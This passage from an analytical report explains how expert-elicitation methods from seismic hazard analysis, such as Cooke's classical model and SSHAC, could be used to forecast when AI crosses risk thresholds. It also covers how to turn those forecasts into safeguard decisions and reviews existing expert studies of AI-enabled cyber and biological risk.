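where χ²₃ is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom. C is approximately the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. A score near 1 is good, and a score near 0 means that luck is a poor explanation for the mismatch.

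An expert could be well calibrated by giving enormous ranges, so the model also has an information score. On each question the analyst takes an interval that contains every expert's quantiles and the true answer, if known, and widens it by 10 percent. The score compares the expert's distribution with a flat one over that interval:

Information = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the share of the interval that lies between the expert's quantiles. On a scale from 0 to 100, the answers 40, 50 and 60 score 1.15, and the answers 20, 50 and 80 score 0.23. The analyst averages this score over the questions and multiplies the average by the calibration score.

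An expert whose calibration score is below a cutoff gets no weight. The analyst tries different cutoffs and keeps the one that gives the combined forecast the best score on the seed questions. Each remaining expert gets a weight proportional to the product of their calibration and information scores, and the analyst takes the weighted arithmetic average of the experts' distributions. The cutoff also helps make the scoring rule "proper", meaning that in the long run experts score best by stating what they really think.

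Suppose the three experts from the earlier example have answered ten seed questions, and the analyst chooses a cutoff of 0.05:

| Forecast | True answers in the four intervals | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0, 2, 4, 4 | 0.006 | 1.15 | 0.007 | 0 |
| 10% | 0, 5, 5, 0 | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0.125 | 0.43 |
| 60% | 0, 4, 4, 2 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.165 | 0.57 |

The combined forecast is 39 percent, compared with 24 percent under equal weights. If the experts who gave 1 and 60 percent had swapped results on the seed questions, the forecast would be 5 percent. The expert who gave 1 percent gets little weight despite giving narrow ranges, because calibration scores vary far more than information scores. In the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke examined, the best expert's calibration score was typically 890,000 times the worst expert's.

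*Performance-based expert judgement* (Aspinall, 2005) describes a way to soften this. Scientists on the Caribbean island of Montserrat used the classical model to advise the authorities during a volcanic eruption, and usually turned down a setting called calibration power, which multiplies the mismatch before the analyst computes the score. At a quarter of full power, the ratio between the calibration scores of the experts who gave 1 and 10 percent would fall from 92 to 2.4. Aspinall also suggested using the classical model in seismic hazard studies to deal with people like Livermore's fifth expert.

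### Does scoring beat equal weights?

Colson and Cooke's 33 studies, dating from 2006 to 2015, each had 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 seed questions. Performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of them, and their combined score (calibration times information) was typically 3.4 times as high. But that comparison uses the same seed questions to set the weights and to grade the result, which favors performance weights.

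The fairer test is to set the weights with some of the seeds and grade the result on the others. Colson and Cooke used 80 percent of the seeds to set the weights. Performance weights did better in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen about one time in a thousand if neither method were better.

Performance weighting does better overall because it produces narrower ranges. On the held-out questions, the performance-weighted forecast was about twice as informative as the equal-weighted one, but its calibration score was only 75 percent as high. Colson and Cooke consider that difference small because calibration scores vary so much. Still, a team that worries mainly about the true answer falling outside its range could reasonably prefer equal weights.

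Cooke invented the method, so checks by other people matter. Robert Clemen first raised the problem of testing the weights on the same seed questions used to set them. He removed one seed question at a time, recomputed the weights and tested the result on the missing question. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng applied the same test to 28 studies and found a significant advantage for performance weights, but they found no significant advantage when they later applied it to 40 studies.

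Cooke replies that removing one seed at a time is biased against performance weights. Suppose one expert says that a coin has an 80 percent chance of landing heads and another says 20 percent. After five heads and five tails, they deserve equal weights, and the combined forecast is 50 percent. If the analyst removes one of the tails, the expert who favors heads gets four times the weight of the other, and the forecast for tails drops to 32 percent. The analyst then tests that forecast on the removed tail. Removing a head lowers the forecast for heads in the same way. Over ten tosses, the probability that the combined forecast gives to the actual results appears about 100 times lower than it really is.

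The reply is correct about the test, but it also shows how much the weights can depend on a single question. In real studies, removing one seed can change an expert's calibration score by a factor of three or more. Eggstaff and colleagues avoided this problem by trying every possible split of the seeds in 62 studies, and performance weights did significantly better. The performance-weighted median was closer to the truth in 74 percent of 75 million predictions. There were exceptions among later studies, such as San Diego, where equal weights did better no matter how many seeds Colson and Cooke used to set the performance weights.

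In 12 of the 33 studies, one version of the classical model gave all the weight to a single expert. The calculation may be sound, but a forecast based on one expert would be hard to defend as a fair picture of what the field knows, which is what SSHAC asks for.

### Procedures that combine discussion with calculation

Australia used the classical model for its 2018 national seismic hazard assessment. Large earthquakes are rare there and the records are short, so seismologists had too little data to tell which model of the hazard was best. Geoscience Australia, a government agency, invited experts to propose peer-reviewed models of earthquake sources and received 16, according to Griffin, Gerstenberger and colleagues. The assessment also considered up to 20 published ground-motion models.

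Seventeen experts attended two workshops in March 2017 and weighted the models by how strongly they believed each was the "true" one. They also answered calibration questions, which tested their knowledge of the subject and how well they knew the limits of that knowledge. The organizers used the results to weight the experts, then combined the experts' weights for the models and put them into the logic trees.

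The Australian study is the closest precedent for using both methods together. SSHAC's integration team would have replaced the experts' separate weights with a single set that the team had to justify. The Australian procedure is easier to reproduce, because anyone with the answers can repeat the calculation. But a good score on the calibration questions doesn't show that an expert can tell which of 16 models is best.

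In the Delphi method, experts separately answer a questionnaire, read an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and revise their own answers. They repeat this until the answers stop changing much or the planned number of rounds is complete. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague, but the experts can't question each other directly. Delphi studies can take a long time, and experts can drop out. Sarma and colleagues mention a new version that uses generative AI to support the process and might reduce both problems.

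The IDEA protocol adds a discussion between two rounds of private estimates. Each expert first investigates the question alone and, for a probability, gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess. The experts then see all the answers without names and discuss their reasons with a facilitator, who tries to clear up misunderstandings but doesn't press for agreement. After each expert gives a second estimate, the organizers combine these mathematically, usually with equal weights, though they can use seed questions to set unequal ones.

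A Delphi or IDEA panel is much quicker to run than a Level 3 study, but no team has to justify the final weights, and no peer review panel checks whether an important model is missing.

### Seed questions for AI

Good seeds resemble the real question and have answers the experts don't know. AI researchers have read most published results, so old benchmark scores won't work, but results that testers haven't yet published might. For example, in the weeks between AISI's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra and its report, a team could have asked its experts how many of the 12 runs on Zero Energy had succeeded, at what median cost and in how many hours. Those questions are close to the one about a staffed network, and the report would have answered them within weeks.

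Company risk levels can also serve as seeds. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored 421 people who forecast, among other things, whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings during 2025. The median forecaster gave a 60 percent chance to an increase from low to medium for cybersecurity and 65 percent for model autonomy, but only 30 percent to an increase from medium to high for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Many forecasters had doubted that models could give non-experts meaningful help. All three increases happened. OpenAI dropped its persuasion category during the year, so nobody could score that question.

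Benchmark forecasts are easier to score, but they were least accurate on the benchmark that mattered most for security. The same forecasters predicted a score of 40 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the actual score was 40.7 percent. They predicted 62 percent on Cybench, which consists of tasks from hacking competitions, but the best model reached 82 percent.

Seed questions need to be worded as carefully as the threshold. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), panelists forecast when a major government would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The event didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models, so an expert who had foreseen almost exactly what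 happened would have received no credit for it.

A more serious problem is that AI seeds depend on each other. The calibration score treats every seed as a separate test, but one unexpected speedup in AI progress can push a dozen benchmarks above everyone's upper limits. In the table above, the expert who gave 1 percent scored 0.006 because four of the ten true values fell above the expert's range. If one speedup caused all four misses, they are closer to one miss in seven independent questions, which would score 0.53 and easily pass the cutoff. Seeds from a period of fast progress will also reward experts who always expect fast progress, whether or not they understand the reasons for it. An AI team should include questions about costs, failures, delays and defenses, where enthusiasm is less likely to help.

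### What forecasters have got right and wrong

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 brought together 169 people. Some were experts in fields such as AI and nuclear war, and others were superforecasters, who have excellent records on mostly geopolitical questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of its 172 questions that have resolved so far. Both groups underestimated AI, and superforecasters did so by more:

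| What AI achieved | Probability from domain experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Yet over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and both overestimated progress in climate technology. Individual forecasters were less accurate than two simple algorithms, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of all the forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, though there was no evidence that the median was more accurate than extending the trend. For an AI study, this suggests that combining forecasts helps a lot and that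 the logic tree should include a simple extrapolation of the trend.

The same institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public repeatedly over three years. Repeating the survey lets the organizers see who changes their mind and why. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts comes from disagreement between them, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. An average of only the experts' best guesses would therefore leave out about half of the uncertainty.

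In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the latest check of LEAP forecasts, LEAP panelist Todd (2026) concludes that superforecasters again underestimated AI the most, along with the public. AI experts did better, but they still expected slower progress than occurred. Most panelists expected METR's time horizon at 80 percent reliability to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it got there in April. Todd forecast that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, higher than most panelists did, but the best score was already 40 percent at the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026.

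Forecasts for programming were also too low on average. Todd's forecast of 23 percent on the benchmark LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026 was well above the average for experts, superforecasters and the public, yet the best result was already 53 percent at the end of 2025. But the top quarter of superforecasters predicted a score of at least 60 percent on the benchmark's hard problems by 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

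Mathematics was the biggest surprise. The median LEAP expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. This early success is consistent with the 60 percent forecast, but Todd describes a personal forecast of 7 percent by the end of 2027 as "woefully off".

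Todd's check exaggerates the pattern somewhat. In October 2026, a question about the end of 2026 could be settled only if AI had already passed the forecast, so the forecasts that were too fast will show up later. Todd's prediction of $225 billion in annualized revenue for the leading companies may be one of them. Some earlier forecasts were too fast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65 percent as fast as in their scenario, and they later raised the figure to about 75 percent. In an older tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus, participants underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of publications, according to *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*.

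### Does short-term skill carry over?

Cooke argues that calibration on short-term questions should carry over to long-term ones. The classical model measures whether experts know how uncertain they ought to be, rather than who knows the most, and someone who gives honest ranges for next month's test results will probably give honest ranges for a threshold crossing in 2028. There is some evidence that pooled forecasts are well calibrated across many subjects. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports on an analysis of about a million resolved questions, in which forecasts generally matched how often events happened, although some highly consequential areas showed systematic bias.

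Some mistakes on short questions would also spoil a threshold forecast. Todd assumed that AI progress would settle halfway between its older rate and the faster one seen since 2024. Todd also treated a rise in a benchmark score from 2 to 4 percent as equivalent to one from 10 to 12 percent, when a doubling from 10 to 20 percent would have been the better comparison. Todd corrected both errors, and the forecasts improved. Either error could mislead an expert weighing doubling times in a logic tree.

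Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe, however, argue that seed questions mostly test how well people express probabilities, according to *Forecasts or fortune-telling* (Rae and Alexander, 2017). A well-calibrated generalist could outscore an overconfident specialist who knows much more about defended networks. Rae and Alexander add that every kind of expertise is weakest when there is little relevant history and nobody understands the causes well. Both conditions apply more strongly to forecasting a successful attack on a staffed network than to forecasting next month's benchmark score.

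AI also seems unusually hard for good forecasters to predict. Alexander (2026) calls this a "forecasting anomaly" in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions, yet in the summer of 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year. Even people with a good record of forecasting AI can soon be wrong. Ajeya Cotra came third of the 421 people in the 2025 survey. In January 2026 Cotra forecast METR's time horizon for the year, and later wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) that the forecast was already clearly too low by early March.

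Thresholds that depend on harm also require other kinds of knowledge. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that people who predicted AI capabilities well by extrapolating straight lines on logarithmic graphs have done worse at predicting politics and culture. Their seed scores would be a poor reason to trust their forecasts of how many criminals will use a new model or how governments will respond.

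In the persuasion tournament, people's short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk. Nobody knows yet whose long-term estimates are right, so this isn't evidence that short-term skill fails to carry over to long-term forecasts. But it does mean that accurate forecasters disagree about the long term roughly as much as inaccurate ones, so giving them more weight in a large group would barely change the combined estimate. Similarly, the 2025 survey found that people who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about the same as people who expected them later.

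In a small group, the weights matter much more, as the shift from 24 to 39 percent in the three-expert example shows, and the weights depend on only a few answers. A SSHAC-style AI study should therefore use seed questions mainly to give the experts feedback before they make their final judgments. An expert who learns that the true answers to four of ten questions fell above their range has a good reason to widen it. The team could also publish the performance-weighted forecast next to the one it justified by argument. If the two differ by 15 points, as they do in the example, the peer review panel should ask which experts account for the gap and whether the seed questions tested anything relevant to the threshold.

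## Deciding what to do with the forecast

The integration team produces a distribution, and someone else has to decide what to do about it. That person receives the mean curve, several fractile curves and a ranking of the sources of uncertainty. The six-path tree gives these curves:

| Curve | Crossed by 12 months | Crossed by 24 months | Reaches 10% after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% fractile | 0% | 0.2% | 38 months |
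| Median | 30% | 96% | 9.5 months |
| Mean | 32% | 67% | 6.6 months |
| 95% fractile | 99% | 100% | 4.1 months |

The mean may not be anyone's forecast. At 24 months it is 67 percent, but none of the six paths gives a figure between 50 and 96 percent. Zanetti, Chiffi and Petrini (2023), in *Epistemic and Non-epistemic Values in Earthquake Engineering*, note that a hazard study, too, may have no expert who thinks the mean is the right estimate to use. The mean also depends on which models the team included. *Handling Uncertainty in Models of Seismic and Postseismic Hazards* recommends treating hazard results as probabilities conditional on the knowledge used to build the tree.

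Fractile curves are easy to read backwards. The 5 percent fractile of the crossing probability comes from the model with the slowest AI progress, so planning for it is incautious, whereas planning for the 5 percent mark on a list of possible crossing dates is cautious because that date is early. In a larger tree, a fractile curve may also follow one model in 2027 and another in 2028, so it needn't match any single view of AI progress.

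### The mean or a fractile

A nuclear regulator makes two choices, according to *Earthquake hazard and risk analysis for natural and induced seismicity* (Bommer, 2022). The first is how rare a level of shaking a plant must be designed to withstand. The second is how confident the regulator wants to be that the hazard study has not underestimated that shaking. In 2005 the journal *Earthquake Spectra* published opposing views on the second choice.

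Norman Abrahamson and Julian Bommer argued that engineers should design for "the fractile that reflects the desired degree of confidence" (quoted by Zanetti and colleagues). A regulator that wants to be 84 percent sure would use the 84 percent fractile, as Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation expects for shaking with an annual frequency of 1 in 10,000. The mean doesn't correspond to a fixed level of confidence, because it moves toward higher fractiles as the shaking gets rarer.

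McGuire, Cornell and Toro (2005), in *The Case for Using Mean Seismic Hazard*, replied that if a decision needs a single curve, the mean is always preferable. The NRC states its safety goals for reactors as mean frequencies, and cost-benefit analyses compare mean losses. Musson (2005), in *Against fractiles*, also defended the mean. Both papers treat aleatory and epistemic uncertainty as parts of one overall probability.

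Most users of hazard studies choose the mean, but the choice is still debated. Abrahamson (2024) told a seismology conference that the mean hazard will often be a poor basis for designing critical structures against ground movement along a fault, and suggested considering a median displacement instead. Todowede prefers the median for explaining grid risk to stakeholders because extreme paths affect it less.

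For AI, the most important argument comes from *Treatment of Uncertainty*, a chapter in the National Research Council's 1997 review. It points out that analysts can often choose whether to call an uncertainty aleatory or epistemic. For example, they can model earthquakes in a region as striking at random, or as coming from particular faults whose positions nobody knows. Both models give about the same mean hazard, but the second has much more epistemic uncertainty, so its fractiles are much further apart. A decision based on a fractile can therefore change even when nobody's beliefs about earthquakes have changed.

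The same thing happens in the six-path tree. If the analyst also treats the doubling time and the required horizon as random scatter, the tree has a single path, and every fractile at 12 months is 32 percent. If the analyst instead turns all the scatter into branches, each branch has an exact crossing date. Branches with 32 percent of the weight have crossed by 12 months and the rest have not, so the median is zero. The mean is 32 percent in all three trees, while the median is 30 percent in the original, 32 percent in the first alternative and zero in the second.

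Abrahamson and Bommer's argument makes more sense for earthquakes than for AI, because shaking recurs. A regulator can reasonably want to be 84 percent sure that the long-run frequency of strong shaking at a site is below a limit. A threshold that AI crosses once has no long-run frequency. For a single crossing, the argument for using the mean therefore still holds, and there is little reason to use a fractile instead.

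### A safeguard that takes a year to build

Suppose a developer reviews its plans once a year and is considering a safeguard that takes 12 months to build and costs $50 million. If AI has crossed the threshold by the time the safeguard is ready, the safeguard will prevent an expected loss of $500 million over the following year. With p as the crossing probability at 12 months, C as the cost and L as the loss, the developer should start now if

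p × L > C, or p > C/L = 0.10

This leaves out the benefit if AI crosses the threshold during the second year. Including it would strengthen the case for starting. Nothing the developer starts today can prevent losses between an early crossing and month 12.

The last column below uses the small shift of 0.06 in the weights described earlier.

| Figure the developer uses | Six-path tree | After the change in weights |
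|---|---|---|
| Mean | 32%: start | 29%: start |
| Median | 30%: start | 1%: wait |
| 5% fractile | 0%: wait | 0%: wait |

On the mean forecast, the developer spends $50 million to prevent an expected loss of $160 million. A developer that used the 5 percent fractile would wait, because that curve takes 38 months to reach 10 percent. If no new evidence arrived, the developer would begin work in month 26, and by the time the safeguard was ready, the mean crossing probability would be 87 percent. The mean curve reaches 10 percent after 6.6 months, so by the same rule the developer should have started more than five months ago.

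The median gives the right answer in the original tree, but only narrowly. Models that put the probability above 10 percent have 55 percent of the weight, and a small change takes them below half. A committee might think 55 percent is too close to even to justify spending the money, even though the expected benefit is three times the cost.

Using a high fractile leads to the opposite mistake. If the safeguard cost $200 million, the probability would have to be above 40 percent to justify buying it. The mean is below that, but the 84 percent fractile is 50 percent, so a developer that used the fractile would spend $200 million to prevent an expected loss of $160 million. If the harm would bankrupt the company or kill people, the developer should put a higher value on the loss rather than raise the probability. A higher loss lowers the probability needed to justify acting.

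Zanetti and colleagues suggest that when the stakes are very high, a decision maker may use the highest estimate, especially if scientists tend to underestimate the risk. This argument has some force for AI, because forecasters have mostly underestimated how fast it would progress. But the team could instead correct for this bias when it sets the weights, so that the peer review panel can question the correction.

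The ranking of uncertainties can also mislead, because it measures their effect on the forecast rather than on the decision. At 12 months, the doubling time and the required horizon contribute almost equally to the variance. Yet for the $50 million safeguard, learning the true doubling time before deciding would be worth about $9.5 million, and learning the required horizon only about $2 million. If the doubling time turned out to be 8 months, the crossing probability would be 0.5 percent, and the developer could save almost the whole cost by not building the safeguard. If the required horizon turned out to be 2,560 hours, the probability would still be 9 percent, so building the safeguard would waste very little.

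### Forecasts that may change

The National Academies chapter, citing a 1995 study by Veneziano, qualifies the case for basing decisions on the mean hazard estimate. The decision should depend only on the current mean if that mean is unlikely to change during the project. Otherwise, the decision maker should also allow for possible changes, because an owner may have to rebuild part of the plant if the estimate rises above a regulatory limit but saves little if it falls.

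AI forecasts change far more often than seismic ones. Suppose the mean is 8 percent, just too low to justify the safeguard, and a test due in six months is equally likely to move it to 1 percent or 15 percent. If the developer waits for the test and the mean rises to 15 percent, it will have lost six months of work on the safeguard. It might therefore start the slowest parts of that work now and cancel them if the mean falls to 1 percent.

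The chapter suggests giving decision makers each expert's own mean curve, so that they can see how the decision would differ depending on which expert made it. These curves don't depend on how the expert divides aleatory from epistemic uncertainty. The chapter acknowledges a weakness, which is that the curves show how the forecast might change only for the case where one of the present experts turns out to be right.

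Mengesha and colleagues argue that governments should rely much less on forecasts. Influenza topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the country's preparations did not anticipate the asymptomatic spread of COVID-19. The researchers propose rating each government capability against many AI scenarios, without assigning probabilities to the scenarios. In their pilot, the ability to mobilize institutions and act jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every decision rule. This ranking is very tentative because they rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice.

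The approach suits cheap preparations that would help in many crises. It helps less with an expensive safeguard against one capability, because a developer that spends the $50 million is implicitly assuming that the crossing probability is above 10 percent.

### Who asks for forecasts

The safety chapter of the European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI), published in 2025, contains the clearest request for a forecast of this kind. Signing the code is voluntary, but developers of the most capable models can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under Measure 1.1, a signatory defines tiers of systemic risk and estimates when it reasonably foresees having a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have already reached. The estimate may be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it may draw on surveys and other developers' forecasts. The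 signatory must also explain its assumptions and uncertainties.

The output of a SSHAC study would fit this description well, though the code doesn't require anything so elaborate. The code calls for "state of the art" risk modeling without defining the term, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* finds no consensus on what it means. The code's rule for releasing models is separate from the timeline estimate. Under Measure 4.2, which the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) reproduces, signatories decide whether to develop, release or use a model based on whether its systemic risks are acceptable.

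METR (2025) wrote an example safety framework for a hypothetical developer, based mainly on the code. The example has sections called "Our forecasting" and "Current forecasts", so a developer that followed it would publish its forecasts along with its test results.

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish how they assess whether a model has reached thresholds for catastrophic risk, but it doesn't require them to estimate when a future model will reach those thresholds. Among company policies, Anthropic's comes closest to requiring a forecast, because its threshold for automated research counts expected acceleration. The OpenAI and Google DeepMind cyber thresholds don't require an estimate of when a model will reach them.

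US nuclear law is more specific about method. According to Kammerer and Ake in the NRC's 2012 guidelines, the regulation on reactor sites requires applicants to address the uncertainty in their estimates of earthquake shaking through an appropriate analysis, such as PSHA. An AI regulator could similarly require an analysis of uncertainty and name one or more acceptable methods.

### What a regulator should ask

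Even for a Level 1 study, NRC's 2018 guidelines provide review criteria and possible questions for the peer review panel at each stage. A regulator deciding whether to rely on a finished AI forecast could ask questions in the same spirit. These are a proposal, based on NRC's requirements for a SSHAC study:

1. Does the forecast cover the same capability, developers and dates as the decision?
2. Which data and models did the team leave out, and why?
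3. Can an outsider reproduce the mean and the fractiles, and what evidence did companies withhold?
4. Did the panel see the work early enough to change it, and which of its objections did the team reject?
5. Is the range wide enough, given how little anyone knows?
6. How much would the weights have to change to reverse the decision?

What a team leaves out of its analysis can matter more than how it weights the rest, so a regulator that asks only about the weights can miss an important omission. The largest earthquake in the company's analysis for the Fukushima nuclear plant was one of magnitude 7.8 in 1938, and the company put the highest tsunami at 6.1 meters. The 2011 tsunami was about 13 meters high. Zanetti and colleagues report that the plant's owner had ignored models that gave higher estimates. The Onagawa plant was closer to the earthquake but survived. Its analysts had included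 an earthquake from the year 869 and estimated a tsunami of up to 13.6 meters.

Seismologists can compare the width of a new study's range with the widths in earlier studies. *Comparison of epistemic uncertainty captured in probabilistic seismic hazard assessments* (Aldama-Bustos and Douglas, 2026) does this for 30 studies of nuclear and other critical sites. It cites earlier work in which the 84th percentile of shaking was about 2.5 times the 16th percentile in studies at the two upper SSHAC levels, but about 1.6 times in some regional and national studies. The paper also warns that such comparisons could anchor new teams to old results. An AI regulator has no comparable set of forecasts, so it would have to judge the width of a range by the team's reasons for it.

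In the six-path tree, the weight on the 2,560-hour requirement would have to rise from 50 to 98 percent before the mean at 12 months fell below 10 percent. A regulator could therefore disagree strongly with the team's weights and still agree that the developer should start.

A regulator doesn't have to accept the forecast, even if all six questions have good answers. The NRC describes its guidelines as "an acceptable framework" for carrying out a hazard study, so it can still find fault with the result. Following the procedure also doesn't guarantee that the range is right. Aldama-Bustos and Douglas found that the SSHAC level had little effect on how much uncertainty a study reported, although studies outside the SSHAC process varied more.

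People sometimes resist a study for reasons that have little to do with its quality. Bommer describes some who rejected hazard estimates because they were attached to earlier ones or disliked evidence that challenged the prevailing view. Plant owners may also object to wide ranges, which usually mean designing for stronger shaking. AI developers would have a similar motive, since a wider range often raises the chance that a model crosses the capability threshold early, which brings forward the cost of safeguards. Switzerland's nuclear regulator refused to accept the results of one Level 4 study as submitted. Before the first workshop, a sponsor that needs approval should therefore agree with the regulator on the exact question and on whether the decision will use the mean.

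## How existing expert studies of AI risk compare

A sponsor that can't afford a SSHAC study might look for numbers in existing expert studies of AI risk. These mostly estimate how much harm AI would do, either at a given level of ability or over a fixed period. A developer planning safeguards needs to know when AI will reach that level, which none of the studies below estimates.

### What the experts estimated

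*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot study of one step in a cyberattack. In the scenario, a criminal group uses targeted emails to get into a large American company and then installs malware. Experts estimated how likely the group was to create the malware successfully with the help of a language model. An earlier group of forecasters had put the chance without a model at 25 percent.

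The researchers described the model's capability using Cybench, the set of hacking competition tasks. Each task has a first-solve time, which is how long the fastest human team took. They picked five tasks with first-solve times from 7 minutes to five and a half hours and, for each task, asked the experts to assume it was the hardest one the model could solve. The estimates were 30 to 35 percent for the models of early 2025 and 40 to 65 percent for a model that could solve the hardest tasks in Cybench.

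SaferAI, which ran the pilot, later extended the approach to whole attacks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* splits the risk into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. Experts use the IDEA protocol to estimate these quantities at about five levels of AI capability. They give a range for each estimate and state how confident they are that it contains the true value. A benchmark task represents each level. The experts assume that a model at that level solves the task more than 90% of the time but usually fails at harder ones.

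A Monte Carlo simulation then combines the answers. It picks an expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's distributions, calculates the annual damage, and repeats this many times. Taking all the values in a draw from the same expert affects the result. Suppose an attack has two steps, and one expert gives each step an 80 percent chance of success while another gives each 20 percent. The experts' overall probabilities are 64 and 4 percent, which average 34 percent. If the simulation picked an expert afresh for each step, the average would be 25 percent, and half the draws would combine two estimates that neither expert holds together.

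*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. A panel of human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one of them, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized business. For the rest, the researchers used language models to simulate experts. In seven of the nine risk models, the best AI of the time raised the expected annual damage, and AI that could do every task in the benchmarks raised it significantly further. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

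*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* covers far more risks in less detail. The experts considered 24 kinds of risk over the five years to late 2030. For each, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic (for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses). For AI with dangerous capabilities, the mean probability of a catastrophe was 21.5 percent if organizations and governments carried on as usual, and 12 percent if they made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk. Eighteen of the 24 risks had at least a 10 percent probability of catastrophe under business as usual.

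A study of biological risk made its assumptions about AI explicit. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 specialists and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median specialist put it at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI had several capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Both figures are for an epidemic in 2028, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, and the higher one assumes that AI has the capabilities by then.

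### From harm to a date

The missing piece is easiest to see in a formula. Let K(t) be the level of AI capability at date t. The chance that an attack succeeds at that date is

P(success at t) = Σ P(K(t) = k) × P(success, given k)

where the sum runs over the capability levels k. The SaferAI studies estimate the second factor. The first has to come from a forecast of when AI will reach each level.

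The midpoints of the pilot's ranges for the criminals' chance of success are 32.5 percent with the models of early 2025 and 52.5 percent with a model that has mastered Cybench. Forecasting their chance of success at a later date also requires the probability that AI will have mastered Cybench by then, which the pilot does not help estimate. If that probability is 40 percent, and AI otherwise stays at its early 2025 level, the criminals' chance of success is 0.4 × 52.5 + 0.6 × 32.5, or 40.5 percent. If the probability of mastery is 80 percent, their chance of success is 48.5 percent.

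The five-year figures have the opposite problem, because they already include each expert's view of when AI will become dangerous, and there is no way to separate it out. One expert might be certain that AI will have dangerous capabilities by 2030 and see a 21.5 percent chance that they lead to catastrophe. Another might give the capabilities a 43 percent chance of arriving by then, and catastrophe a 50 percent chance if they do. Both would report 21.5 percent, but the first would want safeguards much sooner. The category is also too broad to match any company's threshold, since it includes deception, weapons development, persuasion, cyberattacks and AI development.

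A developer with a crossing forecast could still use the SaferAI method to estimate the loss a safeguard would prevent. The decision about the $50 million safeguard in the previous section depended on that loss, and the $500 million figure in the example was invented. A panel of security specialists could estimate the loss the way the ransomware experts did.

### How the panels worked

Murray and colleagues invited 20 experts to the pilot, and 11 accepted. Two of them couldn't attend, two left the online workshop halfway through, and the researchers excluded two more who had misunderstood the question. That left five people with a full set of usable answers. The workshop lasted two hours, and for each task the experts had seven and a half minutes to read the material and make an estimate, five minutes to discuss it, and two and a half to revise.

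They held these discussions in two separate groups, which reached different conclusions. Group A thought that many criminal groups lack technical skill, so a model that could solve hard tasks would help them a lot. Group B thought that real malware development is messier than the tidy, isolated tasks used in competitions, and that few criminals know how to get the most out of a model. On the fourth task, the three remaining members of Group A gave final estimates of 55 to 60 percent, and the two in Group B gave 33 percent. One member of Group A moved from 40 to 55 percent after the discussion.

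The five answers average 48 percent, a figure neither group supported. In a SSHAC workshop on rival models, the two groups would have had to answer each other's arguments and might have found relevant evidence, such as records of how criminals use language models. Instead, each expert heard mostly the arguments that their own group found convincing. The researchers did identify the disagreement clearly, and suggest studying whether competition tasks are a good guide to real attacks.

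The ransomware panel had more time. Murray and colleagues approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each had to give 50 sets of numbers and reasons, covering ten factors at five capability levels, and then do a second round. They worked on their own time, and superforecasters led the discussion at an online workshop between the rounds. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. They also disagreed more as the hypothetical AI became more capable, which matters because threshold forecasts are about highly capable AI.

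The study of 24 risks was a Delphi survey with three online rounds between September and November 2025. Of the 272 participants, 214 completed all three rounds. Participants rated harm only for risks they knew about, so the number of experts per risk ranged from 34 to 163.

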